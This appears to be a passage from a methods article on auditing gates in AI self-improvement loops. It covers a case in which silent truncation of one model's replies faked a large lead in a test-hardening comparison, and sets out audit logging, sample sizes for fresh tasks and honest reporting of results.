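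These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and each update repeated two examples many times, so losses in other loops may differ in size. The cause of the losses is also uncertain. Training for fewer steps did not clearly help, and follow-up experiments could not establish whether the second loss depended on the first update. Developers can easily copy the design to compare two gates. They can let the same proposer run one more round from each gate's choice and from the unchanged incumbent, then score all three results on fresh tasks.

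### When the measuring instrument creates the difference

Even a carefully planned comparison can end up measuring a fault in the software that runs it. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared two models as critics in a loop that strengthens tests. A first model writes tests for a program, and mutation testing plants defects in the program to show which ones the tests miss. The critic then writes tests to catch the missed defects. The result depends on whether a test fails on the defect, so no model judges it.

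The first model was Claude Sonnet 5, and the critic was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. In the original analysis, the loop with the OpenAI critic caught every defect that the loop with the Claude critic caught, and 217 more. The probability of a result this one-sided by chance was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

The software had cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens without reporting it. The limit applied only to Claude, which writes much longer replies. It also cut off some of the first model's tests, but it did the most damage in the loop with Claude as critic. The software rejected the incomplete tests for ordinary-looking reasons and recorded that they had caught nothing. After Otterson fixed this and repeated the affected runs, the difference was five defects to none, with a probability of 0.0625.

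The correction showed that only 32 of the 217 differences were false. These were missed defects in one program, which Claude caught once its replies were complete. The other 185 came from a program on which the repeated run failed four times for another reason, so they dropped out of the comparison without being remeasured.

A reviewer found the fault by reading the finished analysis and asking why those particular rounds had failed. The automatic checks had missed it because it caused no crash. A second review found that each loop had begun with its own newly written tests. On one program, five such starting sets caught between 29 and 45 of 69 defects, so either loop could have had a large lead before its critic did anything.

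Otterson then ran a second experiment in which both critics continued from the same saved tests, five times on each of four programs. Claude caught an average of 78 percent of the remaining defects, and the OpenAI critic caught 17.8 percentage points more (95 percent interval from 3.9 to 34.7). Excluding one run in which Claude again reached the token limit, now 32,000, reduces the lead to 12.9 points. The two set-ups may really differ, but this is uncertain with only four programs, and the difference is far smaller than the original result suggested.

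The same fault could distort a comparison of gates. If a new model reviewer's replies are cut off and the gate counts a missing verdict as a rejection, the reviewer will look stricter than it is. Developers can look for such faults by comparing reply lengths, errors and missing verdicts between the gates. They can also run the old gate twice on the same pool, since any difference between the two runs comes from noise or the software.

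### A minimum audit

To compare gates, the developers need more than the final decisions in the log described earlier. They also need to save the rejected candidates, the agent's attempts, and the verdict of every check in both gates, including checks that would normally be skipped after a failure. They should record the resources each gate used and any manual repairs. Gong and colleagues say that tracing cumulative harm requires examining intermediate versions, so the log should also keep the version accepted in each round.

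The number of fresh tasks depends on the smallest difference worth finding, Δ, and on the share of tasks *q* that exactly one of the two versions solves. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level, the developers need about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

tasks, with one attempt per version. In the fictional round, *q* was 13 out of 40, or 32.5 percent.

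| True difference | Tasks needed if *q* is 10% | Tasks needed if *q* is 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 2,830 |
| 5 points | 310 | 1,010 |
| 10 points | 70 | 250 |

Pooling results from several rounds reduces the number of fresh tasks needed. If the gates chose differently in six rounds, about 170 fresh tasks would be enough to detect an average difference of 5 points in those rounds. Running both choices from each round once on these tasks would cost about $1,700 at $0.84 per attempt. With only 40 fresh tasks, the smallest detectable difference would be about 10 points. These figures are minimums because they assume that the errors in the six comparisons are independent and that the true difference is similar in each round.

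The fresh tasks should stay hidden until both gates have made their choices. If the developers then revise the gate because of the result, they need new tasks to test the revision. A project that expects three audits should reserve three separate sets at the start, because developers otherwise tend to add every available task to the selection set.

The report should give the average score difference between the candidates the two gates chose, with its uncertainty, the number of rounds in which the gates chose differently, and the unchanged incumbent's score on the same tasks. It should also state whether the audit's grader resembles any grader in the gate, and how many candidates the loop scored, since the apparent gain from luck grows with that number. If a gate follows REUSE, the report can include the gate's guaranteed minimum total improvement, though this does not show that another gate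 would have done worse.

Chen and colleagues recommend that developers who cannot repeat the loop limit their claims to the single run they completed. Developers who tested two gates on one saved pool of candidates can say that the new gate chose better from that pool. They can claim that it produces better systems only after running the whole loop several times with each gate.
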